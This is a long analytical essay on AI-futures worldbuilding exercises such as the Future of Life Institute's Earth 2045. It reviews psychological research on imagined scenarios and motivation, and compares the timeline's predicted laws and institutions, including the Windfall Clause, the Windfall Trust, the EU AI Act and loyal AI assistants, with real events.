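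Many experts changed their minds, but they did not become more or less confident overall. At the port, average confidence was 81 per cent both before the workshop and at the end, although about 70 per cent of individual judgements had changed. Of two earlier experiments with students, one found that scenarios lowered confidence and the other found that they raised it.

After the morning session, the experts' judgements had shifted towards whatever suited the future they had studied. At the port, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about investments useful in that future had become more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For wasteful investments, 69 per cent had become less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been certain at the start were much less likely to change their judgements, and changed only 37 per cent of them.

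Part of this shift may come from the way the researchers measured it. They counted an investment as useful if the group with that future gave it enough points, and the same people filled in the questionnaire. If one port manager persuaded the rest of the group, the investment would count as useful and the judgements would be more favourable, whatever the future was like.

The afternoon session seems to have made people more cautious about committing themselves. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, ranging from building specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later:

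| Strategy | Before the workshop | After seeing all the futures |
|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is a sensible response to an uncertain future, and it is the best evidence here that scenarios can improve experts' judgement, but it is still fairly weak. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's opinion, so a day of conversation without scenarios might have had the same effect. Their statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

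The 2019 summit resembled the morning session more than the afternoon one, since everybody worked on a single world. Someone who spends a weekend working on Earth 2045 will probably come to value the Windfall Clause, because a few companies in that world make enormous profits. In A Bright Winter, one of the futures from the Centre for Future Generations, free open-source systems keep prices low, and the clause might never bring in money. Organisers could add an afternoon for participants to judge their proposals in two or three worlds they did not build. Participants might then still support a proposal for inspecting AI laboratories but drop one for spending the windfall.

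### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Imagining a future can change people's predictions, even though organisers say that worldbuilding is not prediction. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Students asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

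In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous year's championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get an invitation to a major end-of-season game. But the two groups made similar predictions about the team's win-loss record, so imagining doesn't affect every judgement.

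Carroll explained his results by the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This usually works, since common events are easy to recall. It goes wrong when an event is easy to picture only because somebody has just asked us to picture it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982) that the effect can extend to behaviour. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners and either told them about the benefits of cable television or asked them to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second, although both groups had heard about the same product.

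Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

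A participant in a worldbuilding exercise may therefore overestimate the likelihood of the familiar parts of the world and underestimate that of the strange parts. A treaty signing is much easier to picture than an economy in which hardly anyone works, because people have seen signings on television, but that is a poor reason to think such an economy unlikely. These experiments lasted minutes and concerned ordinary events. A weekend of worldbuilding could have a larger effect, or participants who are used to arguing about the future could resist it.

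### Why details are persuasive

A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of respondents chose the second answer.

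That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

The last term is at most 1, so the product can't exceed P(A). Respondents seem to have judged how well each answer fitted the description of Linda, and the word "feminist" fitted it very well.

Professionals make the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. The participants found a break in relations easier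 to believe when they had a reason for it.

Imagined worlds give reasons for their events, which can make unlikely events seem plausible. In "Peace Through Prophecy", the United States and China sign a treaty after their AI systems almost start a war. Readers who find a treaty by 2045 unlikely may find this story fairly convincing, although it describes only one way to reach a treaty and so cannot be more likely than a treaty in general. One contest entry had 72 items in its timeline, and each item can make the next seem natural while making the whole history less likely. The five milestones at 70 per cent have the same problem, but good storytelling makes it harder to notice.

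Some critics think the error in the Linda question comes partly from its wording. A respondent might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case the popular answer isn't a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made far fewer errors when they counted cases. In a question about heart attacks and age, about two-thirds of respondents made the error when they estimated percentages, but only a quarter did when they estimated how many out of 100 men fitted each description.

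Organisers could use this by asking participants to imagine 100 histories that all start today. In how many do the United States and China sign a treaty on AI by 2045? In how many of those does a near-war come first? Most people will see that the second number can't be larger.

Whether the bias does harm depends on what people use the imagined world for. They can look for a conflict between hospitals' need for data and a law on data ownership without knowing how likely the law is. But a foundation deciding whether to spend $10 million promoting the law needs an estimate of that likelihood. If its staff have spent a weekend imagining that the law already exists, they should probably get the estimate from someone else.

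### Utopias and high-heeled shoes

An inflated sense of what is possible may help motivate people, since they rarely work hard for something they consider hopeless. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that imagining a good society motivates people. In one experiment, 201 Americans answered questions about their society, and most of them first spent a few minutes describing their own idea of a utopia. Those who did so expressed a stronger wish to do things such as volunteering, donating money or talking to friends about the need for change, averaging 4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 for the others. They were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to defend it, but no more interested in escaping into daydreams.

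The difference of 0.42 points is about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The participants only had to say what they would like to do, which committed them to nothing, and they did so within minutes. Some may also have guessed that a researcher asking about utopia hoped to hear about activism.

Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked 164 female students to imagine wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how good they looked and how much everybody admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful; one thought of a blister forming on her foot. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell slightly in the students who kept fantasising and stayed the same in the others, a difference of only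 about two millimetres of mercury.

In another experiment, 50 students expected to enter an essay contest for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning it felt less energetic than those who imagined things going badly. In a third experiment, students imagined the coming week, some as a perfect week and others however they liked. Those who imagined a perfect week felt less energetic right away and, a week later, reported getting less done. Only 40 students completed this experiment, and the difference in how much they reported getting done barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

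Kappes and Oettingen suggest that a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance, so they relax as if they had already achieved it. They also found that fantasies reduced energy more when they concerned a pressing need. If this applies to AI, people who are very frightened of a catastrophe might relax most after a weekend spent imagining a world where everything turned out well.

The two sets of results may not conflict. A student who imagines a perfect week has little reason to think about what is wrong with her actual week, whereas describing a society without poverty reminds a person that poverty exists. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a utopia compare it with their own society without being asked. The researchers also measured different things, and a person could sincerely intend to volunteer after describing a utopia but still have less energy when the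 time comes.

Worldbuilding can lead participants to think about obstacles or just to imagine a good outcome. Participants who have to explain how three rival powers came to sign a treaty will think about many obstacles, whereas writing a half-page vision in which society is simply wise and prosperous is closer to just imagining a good outcome.

### Robots that do everything

The content of a utopia also matters. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared two ideal cities. The "Green" city had clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everybody. The "Sci-Fi" city had immense energy sources, material wealth for all, and advanced computers and robots that met almost every human need. The experiment is unusually relevant because the Sci-Fi city is close to the abundant future that many people hope AI will bring.

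The first study had 124 participants, some of whom described an ordinary day instead of a city. Those who liked the Green city were more motivated to change society than those who disliked it. Liking the Sci-Fi city made no difference to motivation. Participants could also give some of a $1 bonus to charity, and those who liked the Green city were more likely to donate to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. However, liking a city was not randomly assigned, and some who liked the Green city were probably already environmentalists who would have donated even after describing an ordinary day.

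A second study, with 288 people, gives stronger evidence. Participants who had imagined the Green city said they were more willing to sign petitions and support environmental groups than those who had imagined the Sci-Fi city or an ordinary day. They were also more likely to think that ordinary people could help create the city they had imagined. Fernando and colleagues think this belief explains much of the difference in willingness. Anyone can plant a tree or join a campaign, but few people can design a robot, and many expect technology to advance whatever they do.

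The questions favoured the Green city, since most were about the environment. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted to study engineering, for example, which an admirer of the Sci-Fi city might have wanted to do. They acknowledge this, but point out that the Sci-Fi city didn't increase general motivation to change society or interest in improving the economy either.

The experts who attend AI summits may respond differently from people outside the field, because they can influence technology through their work. An AI researcher who imagines a world of safe, helpful machines may see ways to contribute through their job, while a nurse who hears about the same world on a podcast may conclude that it depends on other people. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a review submitted in December 2019, warns that utopian thinking can increase people's engagement with society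 but also deepen their disengagement.

Worldbuilders who want to motivate the public should give ordinary people a role in the history that leads to the finished world, as well as in the world itself. The timeline of Earth 2045 is mostly about companies, governments and treaties. Adding a nurses' strike over hospital AI in 2031 would give some readers a much clearer idea of the part they could play.

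### Future first, then the obstacles

Gabriele Oettingen, who co-wrote the study of shoes, has spent much of her career on mental contrasting, a technique that may prevent fantasies from making people complacent. People imagine a future they want and then think about what stands in its way now. Someone who wants to pass an exam might picture passing it, then consider that she looks at her phone whenever she sits down to study.

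The technique doesn't motivate everybody. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) explains that it ties people's commitment more closely to their expectations. Those who think they can overcome the obstacle become more committed, while those who think they can't may give up. Giving up is often useful for an individual, who can pursue another goal instead, but it may be less welcome to a summit organiser who wants everybody to leave inspired. If participants think a treaty between the great powers is hopeless, contrasting it with today's politics could lead them to drop the treaty and work on something they can influence.

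Oettingen and colleagues also found that the method works with feared futures, where people imagine something bad and then consider what in the present stands in its way. This suggests that dystopias can also lead to commitment if people go on to think about the present. How people use a vision could therefore matter as much as how hopeful it is, though Yelizarova may be right that people need more hopeful ones.

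The order seems to matter too. Fernando and colleagues divided 197 Americans into five groups. One group described only their ordinary lives, another only their current society, and a third only a utopia. A fourth described a utopia and then current society, and a fifth did the reverse. People who described only a utopia, or described it first, were more willing to act than those who had not imagined one, but people who began with current society were not. Describing current society after the utopia made people no more willing to act than describing the utopia alone, which is odd if the contrast motivates people. With only about 40 people in each group, either result could be partly due to chance.

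Organisers may as well follow this order, since it takes no extra effort. The summit roughly did, with the imagined world on Friday and projects for the present on Saturday afternoon. Contest entrants had to fill in a timeline from 2022 to 2045, so they could easily have begun with today's problems. They might have done better to write the story about a day in 2045 first and work backwards.

Participants should also choose obstacles they can do something about. Suppose a law professor imagines a world in which AI assistants keep their owners' secrets. "I haven't got a research assistant to help me draft the rule" is a more useful obstacle than "Governments are slow", which she can't change. She can address the lack of help with an if-then plan, such as "If the university opens its grant competition in May, I will apply for six months of help."

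Researchers often combine mental contrasting with plans of this kind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions on Goal Attainment* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 21 studies and found a benefit of about a third of a standard deviation. The true benefit may be slightly smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. Most of these studies concerned personal goals that people can pursue alone, such as exercising or studying, whereas the law professor also needs a parliament to act.

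### A trial that could settle it

None of these experiments shows whether building a hopeful world with AI is better than talking about AI policy for the same length of time. A randomised trial could find out. Organisers would recruit people with various jobs and opinions, including some who dislike the idea of worldbuilding, and assign them at random to one of three weekends:

- Some build a hopeful world for 2045, then identify present obstacles and make plans.
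- Others do the same exercises, but discuss the present obstacles before they build the world.
- The rest hear the same talks and discuss the same policies without imagining a world.

Everyone would work in groups of six, with equally good facilitators and food. A lively weekend with interesting strangers can be inspiring in itself, and without the ordinary discussion as a comparison, nobody could separate that effect from the effect of worldbuilding.

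The trial would need far more people than a summit. Suppose the effect is as large as the one Fernando and colleagues found for describing a utopia, 0.34 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers need about 136 people in each kind of weekend. But members of a group influence one another, so six people in one group provide less information than six strangers. If a tenth of the variation in results is between groups, the researchers have to multiply the number by:

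1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5

That makes 204 people, or 34 groups, for each kind of weekend, and 612 people in total. The summit had between 40 and 105 participants, and the contest had only 352. An online version could include 612 people at a reasonable cost, though video calls might make the experience less memorable.

Organisers could test whether worldbuilding reveals hidden connections by giving everyone the same unfamiliar proposal, such as a tax on robots, and asking for its likely side effects. Experts who didn't know which weekend each person had attended would count the plausible answers. They could also count and rate the different policies participants suggested.

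Before and after the weekend, participants would estimate the chances of several events, including some from the hopeful worlds. If the worldbuilders raised their estimates for those events much more than the people who had only discussed policy, the exercise would have made the events seem more likely without providing new evidence. Questions that resolve within a year would show whether either group's estimates had become more accurate.

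Motivation is best measured by what people do. Organisers could offer participants a small bonus on Sunday and see how much of it they give away. Six months later, they could ask about hours volunteered, grants applied for and proposals drafted, and request documents to confirm the answers. People who had done nothing would probably be the least likely to reply. Kappes and Oettingen lost 9 of their 49 students in a week, so the organisers should withhold part of each participant's fee until the answers arrive.

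## What became of the imagined laws and institutions

Earth 2045's timeline starts in 2021, so by October 2026 its early entries could be compared with real events. The Future of Life Institute called the features of this world "not predictions", so the comparison below doesn't grade them as forecasts. The organisers gave no probabilities, and they worded the entries loosely because participants were supposed to argue about them. But the entries show which events a few well-informed people found believable in early 2019, and in what order they could imagine them happening.

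The last two rows are for later years, but something similar has already happened.

| Year | Entry in the timeline | Nearest real event | How far it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The US announces major AI legislation, with research funding and soft regulation | National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 | Closely: it authorised research spending and called for voluntary standards on risk |
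| 2022 | The EU passes data ownership laws | Data Governance Act (2022) and Data Act (applies from September 2025) | Partly: people gain control over some data, but not ownership |
| 2023 | First company signs the Windfall Clause | OpenAI's cap on investors' returns (2019 to 2025) | Loosely: money above the cap would have gone to a non-profit |
| 2024 | The US passes data ownership laws | American Privacy Rights Act, a bill from 2024 | Hardly: Congress didn't pass it, and it concerned privacy |
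| 2025 | The Windfall Trust starts work | A non-profit called the Windfall Trust, which was being set up in late 2024 | In name and date: it works on policy and is not a global fund |
| 2026 | The EU requires people to be able to tell AI from humans | Article 50 of the AI Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026 | Closely |
| 2028 | A Google DeepMind agent passes a challenging Turing test in public | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passes a five-minute test (March 2025) | Three years early, if the test was hard enough |
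| 2031 | The EU regulates addictive and manipulative AI | Article 5 of the AI Act (applies from February 2025) | Six years early: it bans some seriously harmful manipulation |

Some of the close matches were easy to predict from existing policy. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI research and standards in February 2019, a few weeks before the summit, and California had passed a law in 2018 against using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes.

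Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers more situations than California's law. Developers must design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Developers of image, sound and text generators must mark the output in a way that machines can detect. The EU amended the act in 2026. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment gave generators already on the market more time to add these marks. It did not change the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which is the part of Article 50 closest to the imagined timeline.

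Earth 2045's data laws match existing law less well because they make personal data property. The EU's Data Act lets the owner of a connected car, for example, obtain the data it generates and pass them to an independent garage, but the manufacturer may still keep a copy. Earth 2045 bars websites from requiring personal data as a condition of use, whereas many European news sites ask readers to accept tracking or pay.

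### How hard was the Turing test?

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports on 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36 per cent of the time when it had only minimal instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

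The five-minute limit allowed a median of only eight messages, which doesn't seem like a hard test. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and held the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for a model trained mostly on other languages. They also had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human at the end, 16 picked the machine as the human, and 3 were undecided.

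Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and this misled them more often than it helped. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. The researchers also counted the result as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance, which is more likely in a small experiment. With 36 judges, the data are compatible with people in general being right about twice as often as wrong.

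In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Alan Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. They concluded that claims that a machine had passed were premature. They tested GPT-4, an older model, so their experiment can't show that GPT-4.5 or ChatGPT 5.2 would have failed under the same rules.

A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a much harder test, in which three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece. The timeline doesn't specify a test, so its entry for 2028 came true early by an easy standard but remains open by one as hard as the bet's.

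### Rules came sooner than money

The organisers dated at least one advance in AI too late. Their dates for rules requiring companies to disclose information or stop a practice were about right or too late. Their dates for changes that transfer property or money, such as data ownership and the Windfall Clause, were too early.

The timeline was more accurate about how rich the companies would become. In it, Google reaches $1 trillion in annual revenue in 2030. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018, so it needed to grow by 18 per cent a year to reach that figure. At that rate, its revenue would have been about $437 billion in 2025. It was actually roughly $400 billion.

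One likely reason for the pattern is that a company can release a better model without anyone else's agreement, and a parliament can require a label without making anyone much poorer. But data ownership and profit-sharing take something valuable from companies that have the money to resist. The sample is only eight entries, however, and choosing the nearest event involves some judgement. For example, counting the EU's data laws as a full match would make the organisers look less optimistic about property.

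### A promise to give away a fortune

The Windfall Clause is older than the summit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with a trillion dollars a year as an example threshold. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the details in a short paper (2019) and a longer report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), both titled *The Windfall Clause*.

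Their version is a binding contract, with the threshold set at a yearly pre-tax profit of roughly 1 per cent of world output. World output is now around $110 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.1 trillion. If a company made twice that, and a hypothetical clause took a fifth of everything above the threshold, the company would owe $220 billion, or about $27 for each person on Earth.

Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest, so they can't simply give away its future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early is legal because the promise costs very little in expectation and earns goodwill from employees, customers and governments. If the company in the example has a one in a thousand chance of owing $220 billion in a given year, the expected cost is $220 million. At a one in ten chance, the expected cost rises to $22 billion, and shareholders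 have a much better reason to object.

This argument implies, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, that if directors do their duty, the companies most willing to sign are those least likely to make a windfall soon. Investors may also prefer a rival that has promised nothing. The researchers suggest paying the donation in shares, so that a company could still sell new investors shares with a prior claim on its profits. A company that made a windfall could also be rich enough to evade the contract or influence the courts.

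Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues support that too, but note that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. A company's donation could go to people in countries with no AI industry to tax.

The threshold also makes the summit's timeline harder to believe. If the summit's threshold were also 1 per cent of world output, the first company to cross it, in 2033, would need a yearly profit of about $3 trillion, far more than Google's total revenue in 2030.

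In late 2024, a year after the first signature was due, the Future of Life Institute still described the Clause as a proposed mechanism. Its closest equivalent was probably OpenAI's cap on profits, announced on 11 March 2019, less than three weeks before the summit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything more would go to OpenAI's non-profit. Like the Clause, the cap would give money away only if the company was enormously successful, but it was a company's own rule and covered investors' returns.

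OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. In the timeline, all the major American and British AI groups sign that year. OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, instead received 26 per cent of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250M to AI Economic Transition Work* (2026). The stake has value even if OpenAI never makes a windfall, but the foundation decides how to spend the money, whereas in Earth 2045 everyone holds a share. The foundation's first commitment to economic security in the age of AI was $250 million, about 0.2 per cent of the stake's value.

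### From a global fund to a policy adviser

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three ways to distribute a windfall. Experts could choose the most effective projects, specialised teams could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, or a Windfall Trust could manage the money with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

The Future of Life Institute set out to create the third. In *The Windfall Trust*, it described a fund belonging to all of humanity that would first pay the most economically vulnerable and gradually establish a minimum income for everyone. The institute researched the fund's legal structure, investments, governance and payment formulas. By late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

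The Windfall Trust, the organisation that resulted, does different work from the one imagined. Its founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, had been a policy adviser in the British Cabinet Office and led the Centre for Public Impact, which works with governments. London Futurists' *Windfall Trust and the Economic Singularity* quotes the Trust calling itself a "policy accelerator". The Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of proposals for dealing with job losses and concentrated wealth, and offers to help countries write their own plans. The Trust also publishes a newsletter on AI economics and has run a scenario exercise for the UK.

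Anna Yelizarova, who managed the 2022 worldbuilding contest, became a founding researcher of the Trust. She still argues for a global dividend, but in *The Missing Institution* she considers the original Clause "likely insufficient" today. Companies can move, hide or reinvest their profits. A company with profits of 1.5 per cent of world output might also split in two, leaving both halves below the threshold. Much of the wealth may go to chipmakers, cloud providers and companies that automate their own work, so a clause for AI laboratories would miss it.

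She compares two existing dividends. Alaska pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 in a typical year from its oil wealth, but the state can cut the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Both communities had the revenue before they shared it, whereas a global fund would still have to acquire its wealth. No government has authority over everyone who would benefit from such a fund.

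Yelizarova also warns against handing out shares carelessly. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't understand the vouchers, so they sold them cheaply, and a few buyers became extremely rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, partly because its government explained it to the public and its economy was more stable. These outcomes are a good reason to design a trust before the money arrives, although Earth 2045's rule of one share per person would also need a ban on selling them.

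In July 2026 the Trust held a workshop in Washington with the Partnership on AI, which had helped to organise the 2019 summit. The Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations considered two scenarios for 2030. In one, AI gradually reduces people's hours and makes their earnings less secure. In the other, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. The participants worked backwards to identify actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

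The workshop used backcasting, but it started from two scenarios that nobody had chosen as desirable futures. Using two scenarios probably helps people avoid proposals that suit only one, but it also means they don't have to decide what future they would like. The more popular ideas in the American discussions included taxes on AI wealth, more collective bargaining, and public services that don't depend on having a job. Some participants opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies, and many feared that their proposals were too small for the faster scenario.

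However, OpenAI supported government stakes in April 2026, when it proposed state-backed funds that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI proposes AI driven economic change including robot taxes, public wealth funds* (2026). Such a fund resembles the Windfall Trust but would be national. It would also depend on governments to act, whereas the Clause would commit a company to pay.

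### Where the Trust came from

The summit can't have produced the Windfall Clause, because the organisers included it in the reading they sent out beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a web page archived in October 2018, which suggests they began collecting material five months before the summit.

The origin of the Trust is less clear. Its name appeared in the summit's reading before the Oxford researchers published their report, but the organisers could have taken it from a draft. O'Keefe and colleagues thank Anthony Aguirre for his comments and list a grant from the Future of Life Institute. They also mention that Aguirre had proposed something similar, a public body that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone dividends and votes that they could not sell. So the same small circle was exchanging ideas, and somebody in it had probably thought of a global trust before the participants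 met.

The later organisation clearly grew out of the Future of Life Institute, whose staff had run the summit and the contest. Those exercises could plausibly have influenced it, since people who have imagined an institution in detail may be readier to build it. But when Yelizarova explained where the Clause came from, she credited the Oxford report and mentioned neither exercise, and the Institute did not mention them when it presented the Trust. Its staff could have read the same report and started the same project without having imagined Earth 2045.

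OpenAI's proposed wealth fund has an even weaker link to the exercises. OpenAI helped pay for the Oxford research, and Cullen O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address in the report, so people at the company knew about the Clause. Yelizarova points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a national fund in 2021. Sovereign wealth funds in Norway and Alaska had also been models for decades. Any of these could explain the proposal.

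### Assistants with a duty of loyalty

It is too early to check the timeline's dates for loyal AI assistants, 2029 to 2032, but part of the idea was already law in 2019. In 2017, American regulators confirmed that automated investment advisers owe their clients the same duties as human advisers. These duties fall on the company, which must act in its clients' interests and disclose conflicts of interest, such as payments for recommending a particular fund.

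General assistants are harder to regulate because they do so many things. A loyal assistant asked to book a hotel would recommend a cheaper and better one even if the company that runs the assistant earned a commission from a different chain. In 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers. A legal duty of loyalty would let customers or regulators sue a company that broke such a promise.

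The assistants in Earth 2045 don't report their owners, but OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it could refer users to the police if they seemed about to cause serious physical harm to others. In July 2025, Altman had said that conversations with ChatGPT lacked the legal protection of conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and that he thought this should change.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin had argued since 2014 that companies holding people's data should owe them duties like those doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. In December 2018, three months before the summit, a group of American senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill to impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. They asked how a company that earns its money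 from advertising could also be loyal to the people it advertises to. Balkin's answer is that companies have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legislature can require them to put users first. That seems right in principle, but some companies might have to change how they make money.

The summit had one plausible effect here. A year later, two of its main organisers, Aguirre and Gaia Dempsey, turned one of its premises into a real-world proposal in *AI Loyalty* (2020), written with Harry Surden, a law professor, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist. *AI Loyalty* argued that developers should reduce and disclose conflicts of interest in AI systems and give priority to users. Aguirre credits the worldbuilding with the idea, which is more direct evidence of influence than exists for the Trust.

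It is still only moderate evidence, since the assistants were part of the premises from the start and Balkin's argument was already well known among lawyers. The exercise may have helped extend that argument from online services in general to a personal assistant that acts for its owner. A draft from before the organisers began building Earth 2045, or an account from Surden or Reiner of how they joined, would help settle the question.

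### A resolution in California

The political effect of the Asilomar AI Principles is easier to trace. In August 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution endorsing the 23 principles by name. Lawmakers could not have adopted that text without the conference that produced the principles, so an expert meeting led to a political act.

The resolution was not binding, however, so it did not require anyone to share the prosperity from AI or spend money. Lawmakers could endorse such general statements as easily as the Asilomar participants had.

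The worldbuilding contest has no comparable document so far. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* expresses the staff's hope that the winning worlds would inspire real initiatives, but it does not name one that had. If a government adopted prediction markets, that would not show that "Peace Through Prophecy" had influenced it, since Robin Hanson had proposed governing with them long before the contest. Evidence of influence would have to be a policy that copied something the team had added, such as a treaty with the Delhi Accords' payments from the richest people to the poorest, or an official crediting the entry for the idea.
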